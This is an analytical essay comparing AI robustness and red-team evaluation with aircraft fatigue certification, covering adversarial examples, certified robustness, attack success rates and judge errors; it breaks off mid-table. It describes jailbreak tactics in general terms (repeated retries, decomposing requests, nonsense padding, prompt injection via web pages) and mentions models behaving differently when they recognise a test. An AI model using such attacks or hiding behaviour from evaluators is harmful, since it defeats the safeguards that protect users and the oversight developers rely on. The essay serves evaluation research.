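# Why robustness and adversarial tests do not yet add up to an engineering-grade AI safety evaluation

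## What an engineering-grade safety test must deliver

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use robustness tests and adversarial tests to look for failures in a product before they release it. In a robustness test, testers vary the inputs or the working conditions and check whether the product still behaves correctly. In an adversarial test, they search for inputs that make it fail. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the product, to whom, and with what protections. Engineers who test aircraft parts do something similar, but they can calculate from the test how long a part may stay in service. AI developers have no settled way to make a comparable calculation from their test results.

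An AI model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. Developers release the model as part of a system, which also includes filters, tools, monitoring, access rules and the people who use it. Testing the model alone can give different results from testing the system. For example, a model may answer a dangerous question when testers query it directly, while a filter in the finished system blocks the answer. The filter is a safeguard, which is any measure against harmful output or action, from training a model to refuse certain requests to banning abusive accounts. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

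Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving correctly when its inputs or conditions change, by accident or on purpose (researchers have several formal definitions). A chatbot lacks robustness if it answers a medical question correctly but gets it wrong when the question contains a spelling mistake, or if it refuses a request but complies when the user rewords it.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is a deliberate search for such failures by people or programs. Yarin Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, illustrates it with an imaginary system that gives cooking instructions. Testers ask how to take chips out of a deep fryer and a cake out of an oven, and the system safely recommends a utensil for the chips and gloves for the cake. When they add that the kitchen has no utensils, it suggests using fingers for the chips, so one answer in two is unsafe. When they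 add that there are no gloves either, both answers are unsafe. The score rose only because the testers tried harder, since the system stayed the same. Gal concludes that a red team's score is a lower bound on the true risk, because more determined testers might always find more failures.

Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that count as successful under a stated scoring rule. A judge, which can be a person or another program, applies the rule to each output. To interpret the rate, a reader also needs the threat model, a description of who is attacking and their access, skill, time and aim.

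These numbers already influence decisions. Many of the policies in which companies set conditions for developing and releasing stronger models rely on tests of AI models, or "evals", according to *We need a Science of Evals*, a 2024 essay by Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) found developers using static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, in their deployment criteria as well as their marketing.

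### A fatigue test, from hazard to service

Metal that easily carries a load once can crack after carrying it many thousands of times, which engineers call fatigue. For most of an aircraft's structure, the manufacturer deals with fatigue by showing that the structure can survive with a crack until inspectors find it. That approach may be impractical for landing gear, so the manufacturer may instead work out a safe life, which is the number of flights or landings after which the airline must replace the part even if it looks undamaged.

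To prevent catastrophic failure, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to show by analysis and test evidence that an aircraft's structure can withstand the repeated loads of its service life "without detectable cracks" (FAA, 2022). The FAA's guidance document *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) describes one accepted way to meet this requirement, but manufacturers may propose another.

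Before breaking anything, the manufacturer defines what "use" means by drawing up a spectrum of all the loads the part will undergo, including gusts, landing impacts, braking and towing. The spectrum is preferably based on statistics measured in real flights, with conservative estimates where those statistics are limited.

Engineers next test a full-scale part that closely matches the production version. The match should extend even to brackets that bear no load and to anti-corrosion coatings, because these can shorten fatigue life. A rig applies the loads repeatedly. One load sequence typically represents a tenth of the expected service life, and the engineers repeat it until the test reaches the duration they want.

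Two parts from the same production line will not crack at the same moment, however, and one test of one part leaves that variation out. Engineers allow for it with a scatter factor:

safe life = test cycles ÷ scatter factor

The FAA sets a base factor of 3. A manufacturer may start from that value with a single test specimen if it understands from similar parts how this one carries loads and fails, its quality control limits variation, and the specimen is representative. Otherwise it must justify its own factor, which can never be lower than 3. The calculation must also account for scatter in the material up to a 99% probability of survival at 95% confidence, meaning the engineers should be 95% sure that at least 99 parts in 100 would last. For example, a hypothetical part that survives 60,000 simulated flights with a final factor of 3 has a safe life of 20,000 flights.

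The test method also has its own error, which laboratories measure by separately testing the same thing. *Analysis of Fatigue Crack Growth Rate Data from Different Laboratories* (1981) covers seven sets of measurements that six laboratories made on nominally the same material under nominally the same loads. It fits a line to each set and compares the lines' positions, slopes and confidence bands. Such studies are still routine for new methods. For example, *Test Method for Relationship between Intrinsic Threshold Stress Intensity Range, Load History* (2025) reports an interlaboratory study of a new way to measure when fatigue cracks begin to grow. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same team repeats a test under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when another team does the test.

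The test also needs an acceptance criterion, a limit fixed in advance that separates pass from fail. In this example, the part must stay free of detectable cracks for its whole permitted life, which already accounts for the scatter factor. The manufacturer must then connect the loads, the specimen, the factor and the result in an argument that the regulator can check. Other industries often write this up as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

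The replacement time goes into a mandatory section of the maintenance instructions, and after certification the manufacturer can extend it only with further evidence, such as data from instruments on aircraft in service or fatigue tests on retired parts. The FAA may even certify an aircraft before the full-scale fatigue test of the airframe is complete, under a rule set in advance. Until the test is finished, no aircraft of that type may fly more than half the number of cycles that the test article has accumulated, so the limit rises as testing continues.

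### When a passed test misleads

The de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, shows how much depends on the links between these steps. When its makers tested the cabin for fatigue, the first cracks appeared after 18,000 pressurisation cycles, and they set a design life of more than 10,000 flights, according to the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of accident studies. Then aircraft began to break up in the air, one of them after only 1,290 cycles, according to This Day in Aviation. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes the fatigue life of the fuselage as "far shorter than testing had revealed".

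The trouble was that the test cabin was tougher than the cabins that carried passengers. Engineers had earlier subjected it to higher pressures to check its strength, and this had relieved the concentrations of stress around its openings, according to a reader's letter in *Testing the Comet*, from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE). A letter is modest evidence, but the mechanism fits the FAA's current guidance that unusually high loads can make metal yield at the tips of cracks and slow their growth.

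The usual safety margin would not have saved the Comet. Dividing the 18,000 test cycles by a scatter factor of 3 gives 6,000 flights, more than four times what the lost aircraft had made. The factor covers variation between similar parts, but it cannot correct for testing the wrong thing. British regulators responded by requiring manufacturers to test a complete pressure cabin that had not been through any earlier strength tests, according to the rule reproduced in Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*.

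### What AI evaluation could borrow

On its own, a fatigue test only shows how much bending a metal part withstands before it cracks. To decide whether to approve an aircraft, engineers need a written account of expected use, experience of how similar parts fail, an allowance for error and a limit they cannot change after seeing the result. They also need someone with the power to refuse approval and a way to reopen the decision when aircraft in service behave differently from the prediction. A framework for AI would have to provide all of this as well as better individual tests.

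Apollo Research argued in 2024 that AI testing was still "much more an art than a science". Its main evidence was that small changes in a test's wording or layout changed the scores. One study it cited found that subtle formatting changes shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another case, replacing the labels (A) and (B) with numbers, or adding a space, shifted accuracy by about five points. The models behind those figures are now old, and some readers objected at the time that moderate extra training would remove much of the effect, but Apollo's general complaint did not depend on these figures. Apollo pointed out that even shoe manufacturers bend their products repeatedly to learn how the material wears, and it wanted AI tests to become comparably predictive.

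The essay used aviation as a model for how this might happen. Early pioneers mostly tried to get planes to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, manufacturers and governments began to agree on basic standards, and from about 1960 regulators enforced detailed rules backed by statistical analysis. Apollo wrote that if AI testing became equally mature, evaluators could state exactly what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, and whether a rerun gives the same result. They might also offer a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use. Apollo presented this as a call for research and did not claim to have the methods.

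Weidinger and colleagues, who came from AI companies and universities, looked at more fields and drew three lessons. Measures should track real-world performance, researchers should keep refining them, and the institutions that do this work need funding. In car safety, refinement meant changing what regulators measured as well as improving their instruments. The car industry first blamed accidents on drivers and responded with licences and driver education. Attention later turned to "crashworthiness", how well the vehicle itself protects people in a collision, and European rules eventually widened the idea to include pedestrians and cyclists.

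An example from medicine shows why products need monitoring after release. Reports to a US database of adverse events helped researchers link a COVID-19 vaccine to inflammation of the heart muscle, and health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. By contrast, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations had considered how people interact with the system by December 2023, according to a survey that Weidinger and colleagues cite. They thought red teaming did not fill this gap, because it also fell well short of systematic assessment.

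They did not think AI could simply copy the older fields. Developers deliberately leave a general-purpose system open to many uses, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure. The same input can produce different outputs, and people may form relationships with a chatbot, with risks that emerge over months. These are reasons to expect slower progress than Apollo's aviation timeline might suggest, but a developer should still specify the use it has tested for.

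### Showing that something will not happen

Readers who replied to Apollo found a weakness in the aircraft comparison. A manufacturer has to show that a plane can do something, such as fly a certain distance safely, while an AI developer often has to show that a system will not do something, whatever a user types. A successful flight is direct evidence that the plane can do what is claimed, but a harmless answer to one input doesn't establish that the system will respond harmlessly to inputs nobody has tried.

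*Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a later challenge to Apollo, goes further and questions whether better design and wider coverage could ever close this gap for black-box tests, which observe only a model's inputs and outputs. Gal's kitchen example supports the same doubt. If a red team's score is only a lower bound, a low score may mean that the system is safe or that the team didn't search hard enough.

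Yet aviation regulators do require evidence of absence. Under the FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), a manufacturer must demonstrate with full-scale tests that widespread cracking "will not occur within the design service goal of the airplane". The claim is testable because it is limited to the design service goal. The FAA accepts that such cracking is certain if an aircraft flies for long enough without intervention, and it calls planning for indefinite operation "an unbounded problem". It therefore limits the number of flights, and the manufacturer must produce new evidence to go beyond that limit.

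AI developers can also set bounds by restricting who may use a system, which tools it can reach and how long a session may last. But those bounds still allow far more variation than an aircraft's do. Temperature, pressure, humidity and speed describe much of what matters about a wing's surroundings, whereas text can vary in more ways than anyone can list, and a small change in wording may produce a large change in behaviour. Attackers also look for a system's weak points, while turbulence strikes a wing without regard to where it is weakest.

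The party being tested may also have an incentive to pass without being safe. Gal cites the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which US regulators found that the company's cars reduced their pollution under laboratory conditions. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. To address part of this problem, Gal recommends that different people design the safety measure and attack the system, because the designer has to close loopholes in the measure while the attacker has to find them.

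The objection to the aircraft comparison therefore defeats a claim such as "no input will ever produce this harm". It is much weaker against a limited claim, such as one that harmful outputs will stay below a certain rate under stated access rules and against attackers with stated resources. Limited claims are the ones worth holding to an engineering standard.

### From a test result to a release

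A developer needs seven premises to get from "the system did well in our tests" to "we may release it". Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, running more pressure cycles on the same Comet cabin would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

1. The developer has defined the property. It has stated which system it means, what counts as a failure, in what use and under what threat model.

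2. The measure tracks that property, and it repeats. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property its designers have in mind. An attack success rate lacks it if the judge counts harmless nonsense as a success, and it is of little use if a second team gets a very different figure.

3. The search was strong enough. Testers tried as hard as the attackers in the threat model would, including with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. They can check their method on a positive control, a system they know to have the fault.

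4. The sample bounds the rate that matters. A failure too rare to turn up in a thousand trials may still happen daily in a system with millions of users.

5. Behaviour in the test carries over to use. The Comet cabin broke this premise through its history. An AI model might break it through evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is under test, which may change how it behaves.

6. Results for the parts combine into a result for the system. Two filters that each stop most attacks may together stop few more than one, if a common-cause failure, a single cause that defeats several protections at once, gets past both.

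7. The remaining risk lies below a stated limit, and the developer fixed that limit before it saw the results.

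## Robustness and how it can be measured

To call a system robust, a developer has to specify which changes it should withstand and what counts as correct behaviour when they happen. Researchers have a standard way of specifying both for image classifiers (programs that assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck"), but not for language models.

### Natural and adversarial robustness

Natural robustness is a model's average performance when conditions shift. For example, a developer might train a road-sign classifier mostly on photos taken in clear weather, but customers will also use it in fog. Engineers can measure its natural robustness to fog by collecting foggy photos and calculating the share it reads correctly.

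Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. An attacker chooses how to alter a photo, so the classifier passes only if no permitted change makes it fail, however unlikely that change would be by chance. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study by a company that sells such tests, similarly distinguishes problems a person could anticipate, such as those caused by fog or a rotated image, from adversarial failures, which come from small changes that nobody would expect to matter.

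A system can have one kind of robustness without the other. A classifier trained on many foggy photos may read signs well in fog, yet an attacker may still make it misread a clear photo by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Even where a model is more accurate than people, an adversary can often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Conversely, a classifier that withstands tiny pixel changes may fail in fog, because fog changes most of the pixels much more.

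### Robust accuracy

For image classifiers, the usual measure of adversarial robustness is robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = share of test images x for which f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of size at most ε

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and ε is the limit on how much an attacker may change the image. Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8/255 of that range, or 8 steps. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so under an ℓ2 limit an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

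Robust accuracy is hard to measure because its definition covers every permitted change, and nobody can try them all. If an attack defeats the classifier on 300 of 1,000 images, robust accuracy is at most 70%, and a better attack might bring it lower. Gal's point about red teams applies here too. If engineers can prove mathematically that the classifier labels another 300 images correctly under every permitted change, robust accuracy is at least 30%.

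Occasionally the two bounds are close enough to give a precise measurement. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, lists a small network tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24%, and its accuracy under the best known attacks is 32.64%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 percentage points. However, the network correctly classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photos, so few people would want to use it.

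### Certifying a radius

Proofs of robustness become difficult as networks grow. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods had not yet worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes). The paper's own method, which builds on earlier work, is not exact, but it works on networks of any size.

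The method wraps the classifier in a simple procedure. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each copy, classifies them all, and returns the category that comes up most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy lands in the winning category and p_B the probability that it lands in the runner-up. The procedure's answer is then certain to stay the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

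R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. If the model labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the split is 99% to 1%, R rises to about 1.16.

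The guarantee works because a small change to the image only moves the centre of the noise. Most of the noisy copies that could arise before the change could also arise after it, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the least favourable classifier that would still give the observed 90%. With that classifier, a change of size d reduces the probability of "cat" to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ turns a position on the curve back into a probability. When d is 0.64, this probability reaches one half and "cat" loses its majority. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier.

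In practice, engineers have to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies. They use a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B, so the certificate holds with a stated level of confidence, just as the safe life of an aircraft part does.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large photo collection on which random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same throughout the radius.

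| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and a change of size 0.64 spread evenly over them would move each by less than half a step on a 255-step scale. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes certified radii as typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and the method as needing a lot of extra computation. This certificate is a guarantee, but it would not cover fog or a rotated camera.

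### How image defences kept failing

Most proposed defences came without a proof of robustness. Their designers attacked them and reported how accurate the classifier remained. The attack typically computed a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. It then changed the image slightly in the direction that increased the error, kept the total change within the limit, and repeated the process.

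Athalye and colleagues showed how misleading this could be in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine uncertified defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on spoiling the gradient. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a defence can do this by making the gradient impossible to compute correctly, making it random, or passing it through so many steps that it becomes extremely large or close to zero. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Altered images that fool the classifier still exist, and Athalye and colleagues developed ways to find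 them for each type of defence.

Researchers then began to expect designers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried to do this. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The result therefore depends on the tester's skill, which is a problem for anyone who wants a standard test.

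In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) automated as much of robustness testing as they could. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks with settings that the tester doesn't need to adjust. One of their experiments shows how a standard attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. They divided all of a published classifier's internal scores by the same number. Its decisions did not change, since the highest score stayed the highest, but a standard attack that had been ineffective worked much better. The original scores had been so extreme that the computer rounded the attack's gradient to zero.

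Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test that every new defence should pass and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench turned this minimum into a shared leaderboard. According to the paper *RobustBench*, it restricts the kinds of model it accepts, runs AutoAttack on them, and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks that might lower a score. An ordinary model scored 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 photos and 0% under attack. The paper reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit was 65.87% in late 2020. In April 2026 the top model scored 93.68% on unaltered photos and 73.71% under attack, so it still failed on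 more than a quarter of the attacked photos. The leaderboard then had no entry newer than 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the top robust accuracy was only 42.66%.

The outside attacks have changed the rankings. One classifier scored 71.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it fifth, but another attack reduced its score to 64.20%, and it now ranks sixteenth. MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but ranks second because a more suitable attack reduced its score to 73.10%. Even when a property is precisely defined and has a standard test, the published score can be several points too high until someone tries a stronger attack.

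Robust models also tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, which the leaderboard does not make obvious. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this difference between models of identical design and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A company deciding whether to release a robust classifier would have to weigh the attacks it prevents against these extra everyday mistakes.

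Robustness also depends on the choice of limit. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images, has held up better than most defences, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that its protection does not transfer from one threat model to another. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 models face several kinds of change. This figure comes from a single-author preprint and needs confirmation.

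The image researchers agreed on a property, tested it in a common way, and let other people challenge the results, which is an achievement an engineer would recognise. But real attackers have no reason to stay within the 8/255 limit, so even a perfect score would not show how well the classifier would perform in use.

### Why language models lack an equivalent

Limiting the size of a change makes sense for images because the correct answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the classifier should answer "dog", so researchers need to require that the picture stays essentially the same. A jailbreak has no original message to stay close to. If a developer wants a model never to explain how to build a bomb, that applies to every possible message. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that researchers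 therefore almost always let the attacker use any text.

Counting changed letters or words would not be a useful way to limit how much a test can alter a prompt, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Tests still need some rule about which inputs are allowed. A user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it has technically obtained harmful output without revealing a new weakness.

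The output is just as hard to define. A photo of a cat has one correct label, but a question may have many good answers and many bad ones. A chatbot that refuses every request would resist every jailbreak but be useless, so evaluators also have to measure helpfulness across an open-ended range of tasks. They need a judge to decide which answers are harmful, and Rando and colleagues note that people without specialist knowledge struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

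Whether an answer is harmful may also depend on who receives it. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that a tool for novelists might reasonably write a violent or sexual scene that a maths tutor for children should not. They add that libraries and reputable websites already contain plenty of information that could help someone commit a crime, so the same facts may add little danger in one setting and more in another.

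Rando and colleagues conclude that research on attacks has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, before anyone had solved the simpler image problem. They fear another decade without meaningful progress. Their position paper argues from case studies and reports no new measurements.

Rando and colleagues also discuss reasons to think they are too gloomy. Preventing jailbreaks might be easier than protecting image classifiers, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier has to recognise guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it. The researchers answer that a user can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it unclear which response counts as the failure. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but see little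 improvement in the worst case.

One case study suggests that the difficulty varies. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, to make it do something its user did not ask for. Testers can often check directly whether an attack worked, for example by seeing whether the agent sent an unauthorised email, although the range of possible attacks is still unlimited.

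International standards do not supply the missing definition. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, published in 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods, which use mathematical proof. A proof needs a precisely stated property, so a developer would have to define "harmful" before proving that its chatbot avoids harm.

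### Whether a narrow specification is enough

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, agree that no single definition of harm will suit every language model. They think testers should therefore examine a particular product against its own safety specification. Testers would know in advance what counts as a breach and how to measure it, and would work from a realistic threat model.

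Suppose pupils log in to the children's maths tutor through their school, each session ends after 40 messages, and a written policy lists the content the tutor must never produce. The developer could then claim that an attacker with one pupil's account and ten hours will obtain that content in fewer than a stated share of sessions. This claim is worth testing because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. It limits the attacker's access and effort, whereas the image definition limits the size of the change.

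The objection therefore succeeds for products like this one, and the first premise is achievable. But the developer would still have nothing like the certified radius. Randomised smoothing relies on a distance between images, and Rando and colleagues know of no defence for language models whose security anyone can formally quantify, so the developer can only test the tutor by attacking it.

The specification may also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a product that refuses some hate speech and amplifies the rest because its owner has no clear policy on it. They want testers to look for harms outside the specification too, partly because the people who wrote it could not have anticipated every future threat. A more basic problem is that a company could pass by writing lenient rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the case for a common standard of harm, which would let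 researchers assess risks to society whatever a developer's policy allows, but they think it would require ethical judgements that people disagree about.

Their proposal helps least with general-purpose chatbots and with models that developers sell for other companies to build on. In those cases, as they recognise, the product is almost the same as the model, so there is no narrow use to write a specification around. A developer can still pick out a few severe harms and define them closely enough to test. Wang and colleagues note that one set of instructions for a biological weapon may matter more than a hundred minor policy breaches, so a specification covering only the worst outcomes could still inform a decision about whether to release the model.

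## What an attack success rate measures, and whether it repeats

An attack success rate depends on the model, the attacks the testers chose, the number of attempts they made, the judge that scored the answers, and the configuration, which includes the model's settings and standing instructions. Changing any one of these can change the rate a lot. So if testers report that 2% of their attacks on the children's maths tutor succeeded, it doesn't follow that the tutor is 98% safe. The second premise requires the rate to track the property the developer cares about, and to be about the same when another team measures it.

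### When two rates can be compared

Developers usually want to compare attack success rates, for example to learn whether a new model resists attacks better than the old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), examines when the rates can support such a conclusion. It starts with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Doctors would use these percentages to estimate survival among future patients. If the trial had measured survival after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one, the comparison would be worthless however many patients took part.

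Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities are comparable. The mismatched survival rates fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each reported rate accurately estimates its underlying quantity.

A team can only check these conditions if it has said what the underlying quantity is. For this, the researchers use a threat model with three parts:

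- exact criteria for a successful attack
- a distribution of goals, meaning the harmful things attackers might ask for and how often
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information.

Testers then have to substitute a judge for the exact criteria and a list of test prompts for the distribution of goals. For the maths tutor, requests borrowed from a jailbreak study might poorly represent what pupils would try.

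Red teaming can be useful without meeting either condition. A team that finds one serious, unexpected failure has told the developer something important, even if the team can't say how often the failure occurs. The conditions apply once someone treats an attack success rate as a measurement.

### One attempt or a hundred

The simplest attack success rate counts attempts, but many published rates count goals. Testers take 100 harmful requests, try each one several times, and record a success for every request that worked at least once. This makes the number of tries very important. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

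probability of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore becomes much more threatening when the attacker can repeat it:

| Attempts | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 392 | 98.1% |

The last row comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests against one of Meta's Llama 2 models, while the established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two percentages measured different things. For each request, Huang's team collected 392 answers with the new method, 8 under each of 49 configurations, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one for the judge. With the older method, they collected only one answer per request. The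 new method may still be better, but these figures can't show it. A fairer test would have given the older method 392 tries as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of the experiment with 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 models. They varied settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more of the requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance on each try, which made them more likely to succeed at least once in 49.

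An average success rate can hide how well a model withstands a persistent attacker. If each of 100 requests works 1% of the time on one model, while on another model one request always works and the other 99 never do, both models have a single-attempt success rate of 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, an attacker would expect to succeed with about 63 requests on the first model but only one on the second.

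Repeating an unaltered request is also a strong baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries per request, and the best reached an 88% success rate on one Llama 2 model. Most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues later submitted the same requests unaltered to that model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded on 83%. They used a different judge, so the two studies' results are not strictly comparable.

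A developer should take the number of attempts from its threat model. If a pupil can start a new session with the maths tutor every ten minutes, they can have 60 sessions in ten hours. If each session has a 2% chance of success and the sessions are independent, the pupil has about a 70% chance of getting prohibited content at least once. Automatically suspending an account after three suspicious sessions would reduce that to about 6% without changing the model or its 2% rate.

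### When the judge makes mistakes

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so testers often use another AI model as the judge. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the errors feed into the reported rate:

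expected reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity can still greatly inflate a low attack success rate. Suppose it scores 100,000 attempts, of which 100 really succeeded, a true rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 90 of the successes, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 failures. The testers therefore report 1,089 successes, a rate of about 1.1%, which is about eleven times the true rate. More than nine in ten of the flagged answers are false alarms.

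This judge would also make it hard to notice changes in the true rate. The reported rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.00% if the developer fixed the problem completely, and would rise only to about 1.18% if the true rate doubled.

Testers who know the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate, but when failures are rare, small errors in those rates can change the estimate greatly. If the specificity in this example were 99.1% instead of 99%, the same reported 1.09% would imply a true rate of about 0.2% instead of 0.1%. It may be more practical for people to review every flagged answer. They would read 1,089 answers instead of 100,000 and remove the false alarms, but they would still miss the ten successful attacks that the judge did not flag.

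Using the same judge for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge tends to count failed attacks as successes on one system and miss successful attacks on the other, the reported rates could be 60% and 46%, and a buyer would see a 14-point difference between two systems with the same true rate.

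Researchers testing Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, noticed that both their judges often mistook one of its characteristic safe responses for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, the choice of judge changed which of two other models appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge recorded attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT recorded 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Some jailbreaks can also cause judging errors by adding strings of nonsense, which may lead the model to invent a useless answer that a judge may count as harmful help.

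These examples come from older models and do not establish how often today's judges are wrong, but AI companies still report the problem. In November 2026, Anthropic warned in its recommendations for building safety evaluations that AI judges can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers and prefer models from their own developer, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A judge might also pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, introduced in August 2026, tests AI models on a different task, assessing proposals for safety research. Business Standard reports that the model tested agreed with experienced researchers in only 60% of cases.

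Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each type of attack, which jailbreak studies rarely do. Without those figures, a reader cannot tell whether a difference of a few percentage points in attack success rate comes from the models or from the judge's errors.

### Fifteen models under two kinds of attack

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, shows how much the type of attack can matter. In the single-turn test, each model had one chance to answer each of 2,006 prompts. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could respond to what the model said, for instance by rewording a refused request or adopting a role.

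Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows nine of the models. The single-turn figures for the three Nova models are calculated from their multi-turn rates and the differences reported in the study.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
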